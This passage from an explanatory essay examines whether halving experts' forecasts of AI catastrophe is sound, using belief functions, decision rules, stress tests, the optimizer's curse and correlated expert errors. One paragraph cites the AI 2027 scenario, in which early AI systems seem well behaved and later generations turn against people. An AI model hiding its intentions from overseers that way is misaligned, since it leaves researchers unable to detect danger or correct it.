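| No catastrophe | 90% | 45% |
| Don't know | 0% | 50% |

The probability of catastrophe is at least the 5% assigned directly to it. It could be as high as 55%, because the untrusted half of the forecast is "don't know" weight that could all belong to catastrophe, or to any other outcome.

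This solves two of the earlier problems with halving. The 5% and the 45% now add up to 100% with the weight on "don't know", which is the remaining 50%. It also no longer matters whether the expert gives the chance of disaster or of survival, since discounting a 90% chance of survival gives a range from 45% to 95%, which is the same as a 5% to 55% chance of disaster.

The rule also gives sensible results as trust falls. According to *Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023), the trust figure is the listener's degree of belief that the source is reliable, and at zero trust the rule leaves only "don't know", whereas a flat discount reduces the forecast to 0%.

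| Trust in an expert who says 10% | Flat discount | Shafer's range |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 9% | 9% to 19% |
| 75% | 7.5% | 7.5% to 32.5% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% to 55% |
| 25% | 2.5% | 2.5% to 77.5% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% to 100% |

The listener still has to choose the degree of trust. *Threat assessment of a possible Vehicle-Born Improvised Explosive Device using DSmT* (2010), which applies Shafer's rule to intelligence about a suspected car bomb, uses 0.9 for prior information and 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25 for the three other sources, and describes these figures as approximate choices. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* describes two ways to estimate trust. One uses a record of the source's past mistakes, which isn't available for extinction. The other reduces trust in a source the more it conflicts with other sources, so an expert who disagrees with the rest is trusted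 less even if that expert is right. A critic who dismisses 10% as a made-up number can therefore dismiss a trust of one half for the same reason.

Statisticians arrive at the same range by a different route, called *contamination*. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) defines it as mixing a stated probability distribution with any other distribution at all, in fixed proportions. For the expert's 10% and equal proportions, the result is

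0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × *q*

where *q* can be anything from 0 to 100%. A listener who thinks there is an even chance that the expert's whole model is right uses the same formula, but has to choose a value for *q*. With contamination, the listener keeps every value. *An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) gives the general limits. If the untrusted share is *ε* and the stated probability is *p*, the range runs from (1 − *ε*)*p* to (1 − *ε*)*p* + *ε*.

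*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves that the contaminated set consists of all the probability distributions that give every event at least its discounted probability. Halving the expert's forecast is therefore coherent if the listener treats the halved figures as minimums, 5% for catastrophe and 45% for survival, but it is a mistake to treat the 5% as a best estimate.

The two methods differ in how they combine forecasts from more than one expert. Under contamination, a listener can work out a range for each expert and take the lowest and highest values overall. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, and each is half trusted, their ranges are 5% to 55% and 0.5% to 50.5%, so the combined range is 0.5% to 55%. Adding experts can widen this range but never narrow it. Shafer's theory combines sources using a rule from the statistician Arthur Dempster, which assumes that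 the sources are independent. Under this rule, two half-trusted experts who each say 10% give a range of 5.5% to 32%. The upper limit falls from 55% because each expert also gives survival a 90% chance, and the rule counts these as two independent pieces of evidence for survival.

### Deciding with a range

A range doesn't say what to do, so theorists have proposed rules for acting on one. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) reviews those for Shafer's theory, and Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares those for sets of probabilities. Take two of the earlier precautions against a catastrophe that would destroy 200 units of value. Both work one time in four, but the cheap one uses up 1 unit (a 2% threshold) and the expensive one 10 units (a 20% threshold). With a range of 5% to 55%, the main rules give these results:

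| Rule | Probability the listener acts on | Cheap precaution | Expensive precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximax: judge each option by its best case | 5% | take | refuse |
| Maximin: judge each option by its worst case | 55% | take | take |
| Hurwicz: weight the worst and best cases, here equally | 30% | take | take |
| Pignistic: split the "don't know" weight equally | 30% | take | take |
| Maximality: rule out only what another option beats at every probability | none | take | either |

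Someone who halves the expert's forecast and acts on 5% makes the same choices as someone who follows maximax, the most optimistic rule in the table. They have assumed that the half of the forecast they don't trust counts entirely towards safety. People usually halve a forecast to be moderate, but 5% is the least cautious probability in this range.

The Hurwicz rule requires the listener to decide how much weight to put on the worst case. The expensive precaution is worth taking if that weight is above 0.3, but the expert's forecast doesn't help the listener choose the weight. The pignistic rule avoids this choice but depends on how the listener counts the possibilities. If the listener distinguishes three good outcomes, catastrophe becomes one possibility in four and gets a quarter of the "don't know" weight. Its probability then falls to 17.5%, and the listener refuses the expensive precaution.

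*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* raises another difficulty for the pignistic rule. One attractive principle is that an option is at least as good as another if its worst and best outcomes are both at least as good. Anyone who accepts this principle has to reject the pignistic rule, which also averages in the outcomes between the extremes.

Maximality is the most natural way to extend expected value to a range of probabilities. As *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains it, a person prefers one option to another only if it does better at every probability in the range, and may choose any option to which no other is preferred. An older rule, E-admissibility, is stricter and allows only options that are best at some probability in the range. Suppose a half-measure uses up 7 units and works 15% of the time. Maximality allows it, because it beats the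 expensive precaution when the probability is near 5% and beats doing nothing when the probability is near 55%. E-admissibility rules it out, because at every probability one of those two alternatives is better.

The main objection to these permissive rules is that a wide range allows almost any choice. With a range of 5% to 55%, every precaution whose threshold lies in between is optional. Someone who wants to halt AI development and someone who wants to carry on can both claim that the expert's forecast supports them. Making the halt slightly less burdensome wouldn't settle the argument. Any small improvement would break an ordinary tie, but lowering the threshold from 20% to 18% leaves it well inside the range.

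Elga's sharper objection is that a person with a wide range may turn down a sure gain. Suppose a half-trusted expert gives a bank a 10% chance of failing, so that the listener's range is 5% to 55%. One bet wins $8 if the bank survives and loses $22 if it fails. Another wins $24 if it fails and loses $6 if it survives. Together they pay $2 whatever happens. Yet each bet looks bad at some probability in the range, so maximality allows the listener to refuse both if they come one at a time. Defenders of ranges can say that a sensible person would plan to accept both. Elga replies that if the person cares only about money, whether to accept the second bet shouldn't depend on what they did about the first.

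The expert's forecast also has little effect on the top of the range. If the listener half trusts a sceptic who says 0.1%, the range is 0.05% to 50.05%. A listener who follows maximin will therefore take the expensive precaution whether they hear the sceptic or the expert who says 10%. The same would happen with any half-trusted source on any subject, including a physicist who says that a new particle accelerator almost certainly won't destroy the Earth.

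A listener who is sure that *q* is no higher than 20% can narrow the range to between 5% and 15%, and every rule in the table then leads to refusing the expensive precaution. But the listener has to defend the 20%, which is the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify. Ranges show a listener's ignorance, but they still require judgement. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, the philosopher Seamus Bradley defended sets of probabilities as a model of uncertain belief, but reached largely negative conclusions about using them for decisions on climate change.

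### Forecasting smaller disasters

Harford mentions one attempt to give the numbers a better basis, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (which he calls the "Automatic AI Risks Outlook"), in which AI models forecast disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains the method. Each week, several leading AI models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short explanations, and the project publishes the median of their answers. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results, from 10 September 2026, alongside its human experts' answers to similar questions.

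| Chance of a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, according to the AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI, according to the human experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| From any cause, according to the AI models | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |

Harford gives the AI models' figures as under 0.5% by 2030, under 5% by 2050, and 8.5% by 2050 for any cause. The weekly updates may explain why Harford's figure of under 5% is lower than the 6% in the table.

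If the risk builds up evenly between 2030 and 2050, the AI models' figures imply a chance of about 2% by September 2036, when Hubinger's ten-year period ends. That is a fifth of Hubinger's figure, even though it also covers many disasters short of extinction. But the models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5% at the launch.

The reason to listen to AI models is that they now forecast ordinary events about as well as superforecasters. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that it is much less clear whether that skill extends to AI risk. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI models were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how a policy would change a risk. Human and AI forecasters have also kept underestimating AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year,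 and AI has since solved one.

Harford thinks the project's forecasts of smaller losses are useful because people can observe those losses and may learn something about larger ones. The project asks about AI incidents at several levels of severity, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage. The human panel forecast a smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. Both groups thought that the event, if it happens, is as likely as not to happen by 2035, so people could begin to check these forecasts within a decade.

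Small asteroid impacts are a guide to large ones because the same physical process causes both, and because a small impact doesn't change the chance of a large one. Neither condition clearly holds for AI disasters. The panel expected smaller disasters to come mostly from cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure, while Hubinger fears that AI will kill everyone. Some panellists also thought that an early disaster would lead governments to impose safeguards, in which case a larger one would be less likely.

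Smaller disasters could still be evidence for or against an expert's model. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2036. The expert also thinks there is an 80% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2031 if the catastrophe is coming, and a 15% chance otherwise, which is about what the panel's answers imply. If no smaller disaster happens by 2031, the expert should lower the forecast to 2.5%. If one does, the expert should raise it to 37%. The listener could follow the same steps, and would know in advance what would change the expert's mind. But the calculation depends on the 80%, another figure that nobody can check against past cases.

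## The view that the discount is a stress test

People who say "even if the experts are only half right" may not believe the halved number. On the most charitable reading, they are granting the sceptic a lower figure than the expert's and showing that the precaution is worth taking anyway. The 5% is then assumed for the sake of argument, so it doesn't have to follow from Bayes' rule.

Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, described this method in the 1950s. In *Techniques of Systems Analysis*, Kahn and Mann (1957) observed that people who disagree about details often think they must also disagree about a recommendation, when one side could accept the other's assumptions and still prove its case. They called this kind of reasoning an *a fortiori* argument. They say that in early comparisons they "bend over backwards to hurt our system" (extracted in Isegoria's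 *An ingenious analyst can often discover exciting and brilliant but "obvious" things*).

The method suits forecasts that nobody can check. Hodges (1991) pointed out in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* that analysts can't properly test most models of combat against data but can still use them fruitfully. In a stress test, the expert's 10% doesn't have to be accurate, as long as it isn't too high by more than a certain factor. The first step is to work out that factor.

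### How large a discount a precaution survives

A precaution is worth taking if

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *L* the loss it would cause, *r* the share of the risk that the precaution removes and *C* its cost. For the earlier precaution with a 2% threshold, which costs 1 unit and removes a quarter of the risk of losing 200, the left side is 5 at the expert's 10%. Halving the forecast brings it down to 2.5, which is still more than 1. The two sides are equal when the listener keeps only a fifth of the forecast, so the conclusion survives any discount up to 80%.

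| Share of the risk removed | Cost | Action threshold | Largest discount on the 10% that the precaution survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 0.5% | 95% |
| A quarter | 1 | 2% | 80% |
| A quarter | 3 | 6% | 40% |
| A quarter | 10 | 20% | None, because 10% is already too low |

Halving the forecast changes the decision only in the third row. The last column shows how wrong the expert would have to be for each decision to change, which is more useful to a sceptic than the phrase "half right". A sceptic might well think the expert is that wrong. The figures that AI models gave in the Automated AI Risk Outlook imply a chance of about 2% over Hubinger's ten years, which is the break-even point for the precaution in the second row.

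Gowers's calculation fits the same inequality. He had agreed to advise the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman founded in September 2026 after winning a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Gowers argued that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, their work would surely be worth doing. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and 0.1% of that is 8.2 million. The 0.1% is already the product *p* × *r*, so it means a fall of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.9%.

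Discounting the expert's forecast can change the result of this calculation, even though the forecast doesn't appear in it. A fall from 10% to 9.9% means that the mathematicians remove 1% of the risk. If the true risk is 5% and they still remove 1% of it, they save about four million lives instead of eight million. Either number would easily justify a small institute, so the argument still holds if we halve the forecast.

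The weak point is the assumption about how much of the risk the institute would remove. Tsimerman himself thinks an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better theory, especially in the short term. A $100 million institute that removed only a millionth of a 10% risk would save 820 lives in expectation, at about $120,000 each. Nobody has evidence to tell whether the institute would remove 1% of the risk or a millionth. Those two guesses differ by a factor of 10,000, while the expert and the sceptic who halves the forecast differ only by a factor of two.

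### What halving the forecast leaves untested

The precaution with the 2% threshold has a margin of five, so it is still worth taking if two of the estimates are twice their true values. If the probability, the loss and the effect of the precaution are each half what people think, the left side falls from 5 to 0.625, and the precaution isn't worth taking. A test that halves only the probability doesn't check for errors in the other estimates.

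The effect of a precaution is often harder to estimate than the danger. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei admits that Anthropic has repeatedly drawn lines in its voluntary safety rules that seemed important in advance and turned out to be silly. Lawfare similarly criticizes American bills that treat AI as a static technology, because their definitions may not fit future models.

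Some precautions are not worth taking however likely the danger is. Amodei argues that if one company stopped building powerful AI, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if all the companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. If he is right, a halt in the democracies might remove only 1% of the risk. Even for someone who accepted Yampolskiy's 99.99%, the expected benefit would be about 2 units (99.99% × 200 × 1%), less than the cost of 10. People who disagree about such a halt may be disagreeing about Amodei's claim, and discounting the forecast would not settle that.

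Precautions can also create dangers. Amodei warns that taking time over safety could let authoritarian countries get ahead, and that overreacting to the risk of AI-assisted terrorism could lead to a surveillance state. Suppose the precaution with the 2% threshold also adds one percentage point to the chance of another disaster that would do 200 units of damage. This side effect adds 2 units to the precaution's expected cost, raising the total from 1 to 3 and the threshold from 2% to 6%. The precaution is then worth taking at 10% but not at 5%, so a speaker who leaves out the side effect will wrongly report that it passed the test.

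A lower probability may not be the harsher assumption. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that under many modelling assumptions, higher estimates of the risk weaken the case for reducing it. For example, suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction in every century. If that risk is 10%, people who survive this century can expect humanity to last ten centuries, counting this one, but if it is 5%, they can expect twenty.

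Removing a quarter of this century's risk is then worth a quarter of a century at both levels. At 10% it adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of getting ten centuries, and at 5% it adds 1.25 points to the chance of getting twenty. A precaution that lowers the risk by a fixed 0.1 points is worth twice as much at 5% as at 10%, so a speaker who wanted to stress-test it would have to raise the forecast. This affects the argument that extinction is so bad because it would destroy a vast future, but not Gowers's calculation, which counts only people alive today.

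A speaker can also choose the size of the discount to get the result they want. Somebody who wants the precaution in the third row of the table, which survives a cut of up to 40%, can truthfully say that it holds up "even if the experts exaggerate by a third". Kahn and Mann set a higher standard, which was to show that the preferred system wins under any reasonable assumptions. To meet it, the speaker has to decide how large a discount is reasonable before looking at the threshold.

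### Limited rules and waiting

Amodei has publicly put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%, at least as high as the expert's forecast in the running example, yet he asks governments to "intervene as surgically as possible" and impose the least burden necessary. He calls voluntary measures by companies an easy choice, but thinks government rules can destroy economic value, often backfire, and coerce people who doubt the risk and might be right. In the inequality, compulsion raises *C* and the chance of backfiring lowers *r*, so a person with a high *p* can still reject most proposed rules.

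He also wants to start with limited rules while people learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones. A stress test leaves out this option because it compares acting now with never acting. For the precaution with the 2% threshold and a listener whose actual estimate is 5%, acting now has an expected gain of 2.5 − 1, or 1.5 units. Now suppose that a year of research has a one-in-four chance of showing that the risk is 20% and will otherwise show that there is no danger. If the listener waits and acts only if the risk turns out to be 20%, the expected gain is a quarter of 10 − 1, or 2.25 units.

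The extra 0.75 units come entirely from skipping the precaution in the three cases out of four where it would be useless. So waiting helps only if the research could show there is no danger, and Amodei says an honest search for evidence must be able to do that. Waiting can also weaken the precaution. If the precaution would remove only 15% of the risk a year later instead of 25%, the expected gain from waiting falls to 1.25 units, and the listener should act now.

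The evidence may not exist in time. In a discussion of *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a response to Amodei's essay, one commenter asked how Amodei could ever find evidence strong enough to make China stop. The commenter pointed to AI 2027, a scenario of runaway progress in which the early systems are mostly well behaved and only later generations turn against people. Researchers who studied the early systems would therefore find little wrong with them.

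### The most alarming estimate is probably too high

A stress test also assumes that the number being tested is an ordinary estimate. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator, objected to this whole style of argument. He was criticizing the claim that even if a charity wastes 75% of its money, a quarter of its estimated value is still excellent.

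One of his examples came from Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to donate to effective charities. Crouch assumed that a deworming charity wasted the 26% of its budget that didn't go on deworming programmes. This raised the cost of saving a year of healthy life from $3.40 to $4.60, which was still very cheap. The philosopher Toby Ord defended the argument by saying that if 70% of a charity's spending is highly effective, the charity as a whole must be at least 70% as effective. Ord is right, but the test took the $3.40 as given, and Karnofsky thought that figure was the most likely to be wrong.

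There is a particular reason to suspect the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value will be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and the error in each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that option will be disappointed by that much on average. With 30 options, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the disappointment is about 2 standard deviations.

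The effect shrinks when the options really differ. These figures for three options come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their paper, which they published after a reader found that a simulation error had made the disappointment look too small.

| Gap between the options' true values | Average disappointment | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
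| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

This may not matter to people who only want to find the best option. *Valuing Winners* (2026) explains, for randomised experiments, that they need to choose the right option, even if they get its value wrong. But the half-right argument depends on getting the value right, because it compares an estimate with a cost.

Something similar happens to forecasts of catastrophe, because the most alarming ones spread most widely. Suppose the right figure is 1% and each expert's estimate is typically too high or too low by a factor of three, independently of the others. The most alarming of three experts will typically say about 2.5%, and the most alarming of 30 will say about 9%. Halving the first gives 1.3%, which is nearly right. Halving the second gives 4.5%, which would lead the listener to take a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is at least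 2%. The right discount therefore depends on how many experts the most alarming one was selected from.

### When half is exactly right

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. Karnofsky illustrates the idea with restaurants. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over an average of 5 stars from three. He describes a beer-rating website that adds ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. With that formula, the first restaurant would score 4.70 and the second 3.97.

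The same reasoning can produce a flat discount. Suppose a listener thinks that precautions against speculative dangers have benefits that average zero, because some help and others backfire, and that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 units. An analyst multiplies the expert's 10% by the loss and by the precaution's effect and gets a benefit of 5 units. If the analyst's errors also follow a bell curve and average zero, Bayes' rule gives

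expected benefit = estimate / [1 + (*e*/*s*)²]

where *e* is the standard deviation of the errors and *s* that of the true benefits. When the two are equal, the listener should halve the estimate, and should do so whether the analyst says 5 units, 50 or −5. Here is how the share changes with the precision of the estimate, for the precaution that costs 1 unit.

| Standard deviation of the error | Share of the estimate to keep | Expected benefit | Decision |
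|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4 | Take |
| 2 | 50% | 2.5 | Take |
| 4 | 20% | 1 | Break even |
| 6 | 10% | 0.5 | Refuse |
| 20 | 1% | 0.05 | Refuse |

A constant share works here because benefits can be negative, so the prior and the expected report can both be zero. The earlier condition, that the share must equal the prior divided by the expected report, then puts no limit on the share. Probabilities can't be negative, so a listener whose credences in catastrophe averaged zero would have to be certain that it won't happen.

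The formula also implies that a flat discount is wrong when estimates differ in quality. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 30 charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. Half were well studied, with errors of about 50 lives, and half were speculative, with errors of about 200. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and usually the wrong choice. Halving all 30 estimates wouldn't help, because their order would stay the same. The formula instead cuts each well-studied estimate by 20% and each speculative one by 80%. With that correction, the simulated donor chose a well-studied charity 90% of the time and chose correctly about three-quarters of the time.

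Real listeners have to guess both standard deviations. titotal points out that the charities with good data on their true effects are the ones with little uncertainty in the first place. Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky in 2011, warned in the comments that it was meant to show that naive estimates mislead, and that using it for precise calculation would be much harder. The prior can also be centered on the wrong value. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), no method beats a single shrinkage factor when the prior is correct, but the same factor shrinks estimates too much when true effects are much larger than the prior assumes.

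### Why the share should fall as claims grow

Karnofsky objected to ad hoc cuts, such as multiplying an estimate by 10% or 20%, because nobody had checked whether they matched the weakness of the estimate, the strength of the prior and the distance between the two. His extreme case is *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get them. However unlikely the threat, the stranger can name a number large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Someone who says that paying still has enormous expected value even if the stranger is 99.99% likely to be lying is making the half-right argument with a much larger discount.

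Karnofsky supposes that the claim is a wild guess, with an error as large as the claim. If the claimed benefit is *X*, in units where the prior has a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of *X*/(*X*² + 1). Once *X* is greater than 1, a larger claim should therefore raise the estimate less. For a claim of a million, the 99.99% discount leaves 100, while Bayes' rule leaves about a millionth.

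This result depends on the assumption that errors grow in proportion to claims, and Karnofsky gives no general reason for it. A weaker assumption gives a similar result. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* cites Denrell and Liu's 2012 paper "Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability". Suppose half of all analysts are careful, with errors of 0.5, and half are careless, with errors of 3. The listener doesn't know which kind made the claim, but its size is evidence. The table gives the expected benefit under each assumption, with that benefit as a share of the claim in brackets.

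| Claimed benefit | Errors as large as the claim | Analyst may be careful or careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 (50%) | 0.57 (57%) |
| 2 | 0.40 (20%) | 0.78 (39%) |
| 3 | 0.30 (10%) | 0.53 (18%) |
| 4 | 0.24 (6%) | 0.43 (11%) |
| 10 | 0.10 (1%) | 1.00 (10%) |

In the last column, a claim of 4 justifies a lower estimate than a claim of 1, because it almost certainly came from a careless analyst. For larger claims, the share to keep levels off at 10%, which is the right share for careless analysts. A listener who halves every claim discounts the smallest too much and the largest far too little.

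Ord replied to Karnofsky that the bell curve was the wrong prior for Pascal's mugging and for his own work on catastrophic risk, because it makes extreme values almost impossible but the world does contain extreme dangers. Suppose the listener allows a 1% chance that a precaution belongs to a rare class whose benefits vary ten times as widely as usual. If a careful analyst, with errors of 1, claims a benefit of 10, the listener should expect 9.9. If the same claim comes from a wild guess with errors of 10, the listener should expect 0.14. Halving both claims gives 5, which is about half the justified estimate in the first case and about 35 times the justified estimate in the second.

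## Errors that experts share

The usual way to make an estimate more precise is to ask more people, and a more precise estimate needs a smaller discount. Halving a forecast of 10% therefore seems more reasonable when it comes from one researcher than from a thousand. A thousand researchers are unlikely to have all made the same mistake by chance, but they may have made it for the same reason, in which case asking more of them would not correct it.

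In 1906 Francis Galton collected 787 guesses at the weight of an ox and found that their average was very close to the truth, because the high guesses cancelled the low ones. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) retell the story in *Forecast combinations* and add that forecasters' errors rarely cancel like this. Most forecasters use overlapping information and similar methods, so they tend to err in the same direction, and asking more of them doesn't remove an error they all share.

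### What a thousand experts are worth

Suppose each expert's error has two parts, one that all the experts share and one that is the expert's own. Let *r* be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which here is the fraction of the average squared error that comes from the shared part. If one expert's average squared error is 1, the average of *n* experts has a squared error of *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*, because averaging shrinks only the private part. The average of *m* fully independent experts has a squared error of 1/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

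*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the correlation *r* between experts' errors is 0.3, a thousand experts are worth 1,000/300.7, or about 3.3, independent ones. A million would still be worth only about 3.3, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed such limits in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, mainly for experts whose errors follow a joint bell curve. They called the upper bounds "remarkably low" and found that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) offers an intuition for their result, which its subtitle describes as surprising.

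The effective number, *m*, determines how far agreement should reduce a discount. If a listener would move one expert's estimate halfway back towards their own prior, the formula from the restaurant and charity examples gives a discount of 1/(1 + *m*) for a group that agrees.

| Experts who agree | Effective number if *r* is 0.3 | Discount if errors are independent | Discount if *r* is 0.3 | Discount if *r* is 0.6 |
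|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 33% | 39% | 44% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 0.1% | 23% | 38% |

Agreement among experts justifies a smaller discount, but most of the reduction comes from the first few experts. A listener who starts with a 1% prior and works in log odds moves to 3.2% after one expert says 10%. After a thousand experts say 10%, the listener moves to 6% if the experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3 and to almost 10% if the errors are independent.

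Shared errors also matter for a stress test. Suppose each expert is typically wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and the listener has no view of their own. The true figure is then less than half of a single expert's forecast about one time in four. If a thousand experts' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the true figure is less than half of their average forecast about one time in eight. If the errors were independent, this would almost never happen, and halving the average would be pointless. Halving the consensus of a large group therefore protects almost only against errors that the whole group shares.

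Real experts come in clusters that share errors, so it matters whom the listener asks next. A group of 500 experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 is as informative as 1.66 independent experts. Another 500 people from the same group would add about 0.001 to that number, while one equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add 1.

A group of experts who all know one another provides at least as much evidence as one of its members, even if their errors are perfectly correlated. People sometimes dismiss such a group entirely, but if one member's forecast would have moved a listener from 1% to 3.2%, learning that the others are that member's friends is no reason to go back to 1%. If the social circle pushed everyone's estimates upward, that is a bias rather than a correlation, and the listener should subtract it if they know how big it is.

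### When agreement should push a forecast further

The table treats each expert's report as the truth plus an error, like a guess at an ox's weight. But an expert may already have combined the evidence with a starting probability. When several such experts agree, the right combined forecast can be more extreme than any of theirs.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*. In a version of their example, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default. Everyone starts with no idea of the default rate and so forecasts 50%. Each expert then learns how two earlier loans turned out. The first sees two defaults and raises the forecast to 75%. The second sees one default and one repayment and stays at 50%. The average of their forecasts is 62.5%.

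If the experts saw four different loans and three defaulted, the right forecast is 67%. If they had one loan in common, there were only three loans and two defaults, and the right forecast is 60%. The listener should go above the average of the experts' forecasts in the first case and below it in the second, although those forecasts are the same in both.

*Extremizing* means moving a combined forecast further from the starting probability than the average of the individual forecasts. It is right when experts hold separate evidence, because each forecast partly repeats the starting probability, so the average gives it too much weight. Shared evidence has the opposite effect, because the average counts it twice. As experts share more of what they know, the listener should extremize less and may even have to pull the average back toward the starting probability.

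When forecasts are made more extreme, the starting point matters as much as the direction. Lichtendahl and colleagues measure extremity from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one. Several earlier methods push forecasts away from 50% instead. One raises the odds to a power such as 2.5, which turns an average forecast of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) into 0.4% (odds of 1 to 243). If the forecast were of a catastrophe, a listener with a prior of 1% would become less worried, even though the experts' average was ten times that prior.

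Suppose two researchers started at a 1% probability of catastrophe and now say 10%, so each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. If they found entirely different evidence, and one piece would tell us nothing about the other once we knew whether catastrophe was coming, the factors multiply. The odds go from 1:99 to 121:99, a probability of 55%. The straight-line formula for two uncorrelated experts gave 19% because it adds evidence instead of multiplying it. A third such researcher would raise the probability to 93%. If all three had read the same papers and nothing else, it would stay at 10%.

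If three worried researchers each say 10% and their evidence is independent, a listener who started at 1% should conclude that catastrophe is 93% likely. Hardly anyone does, so listeners evidently assume that most of the evidence is shared, and they could try to estimate how much. If two researchers have both read papers that supply a factor of 5.5, and each has found a further factor of 2 in their own work, the listener should multiply the prior odds by 5.5, by 2 and by 2 again, which raises the probability from 1% to 18%. Someone who breaks down experts' forecasts this way therefore has to ask each expert which evidence the others don't have.

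Whether experts are independent also affects ranges. Dempster's rule gave a range of 5.5% to 32% for two half-trusted experts who each say 10%, but it assumes that they are independent sources. If the second expert is repeating the first, the range should stay at 5% to 55%.

A track record could help, because the method of Lichtendahl and colleagues estimates the weights from past outcomes. In tests on more than a million home loans and about 73,000 used cars, it forecast loan defaults and defective cars more accurately than existing methods. But even an endless record isn't always enough. Babichenko and Garber (2018) give an example in *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments*. Three clues each point to the truth three times out of four. One expert sees the first and second clues, and the other sees the second and third. If the second clue points to catastrophe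 and the other two point away from it, each expert sees one clue on each side and says 50%. Anyone who saw all three would say 25%. If all the clues are reversed, the experts still say 50%, but the right answer is 75%. A listener who hears only the two forecasts can't tell these cases apart, however many past cases they have studied.

### People who count one source twice

Listeners could allow for shared evidence informally, but experiments suggest that many don't. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked people to estimate an unknown number from the guesses of four equally reliable computers. In one round the guesses were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. One group saw these guesses. The other group saw the first computer's 12 and reports of 10.5, 11 and 6 from three intermediaries, each of which had averaged the 12 with one of the other guesses.

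Participants in the second group knew how the intermediaries worked, so they could recover the original guesses. A report of 10.5, for instance, is halfway between 12 and 9. Someone who averaged the four numbers on the screen would get 9.88, because all four include the 12. The median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person over ten rounds, with 0 for allowing fully for the overlap and 1 for ignoring it. The median was 0.05 in the group with separate guesses and 0.68 in the group with overlapping reports. The median for overlapping reports was still 0.65 when the maximum payment for accuracy was tripled. It fell to zero in a simpler version of the task, so people can allow for overlap when it is easy to see. When participants traded assets whose value they had to work out from the same reports, prices were too high after an optimistic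 first guess and too low after a pessimistic one.

Someone who treats repeated reports of one forecast as separate forecasts can be too worried or too calm, depending on which forecast is repeated. A reader who saw Hubinger's forecast in Axios, Tom's Hardware and Maxwell's article saw one forecast three times, as did a reader of three columns that all rely on the same superforecasters' figure. Halving their estimates would partly correct the first reader's error but make the second reader's worse.

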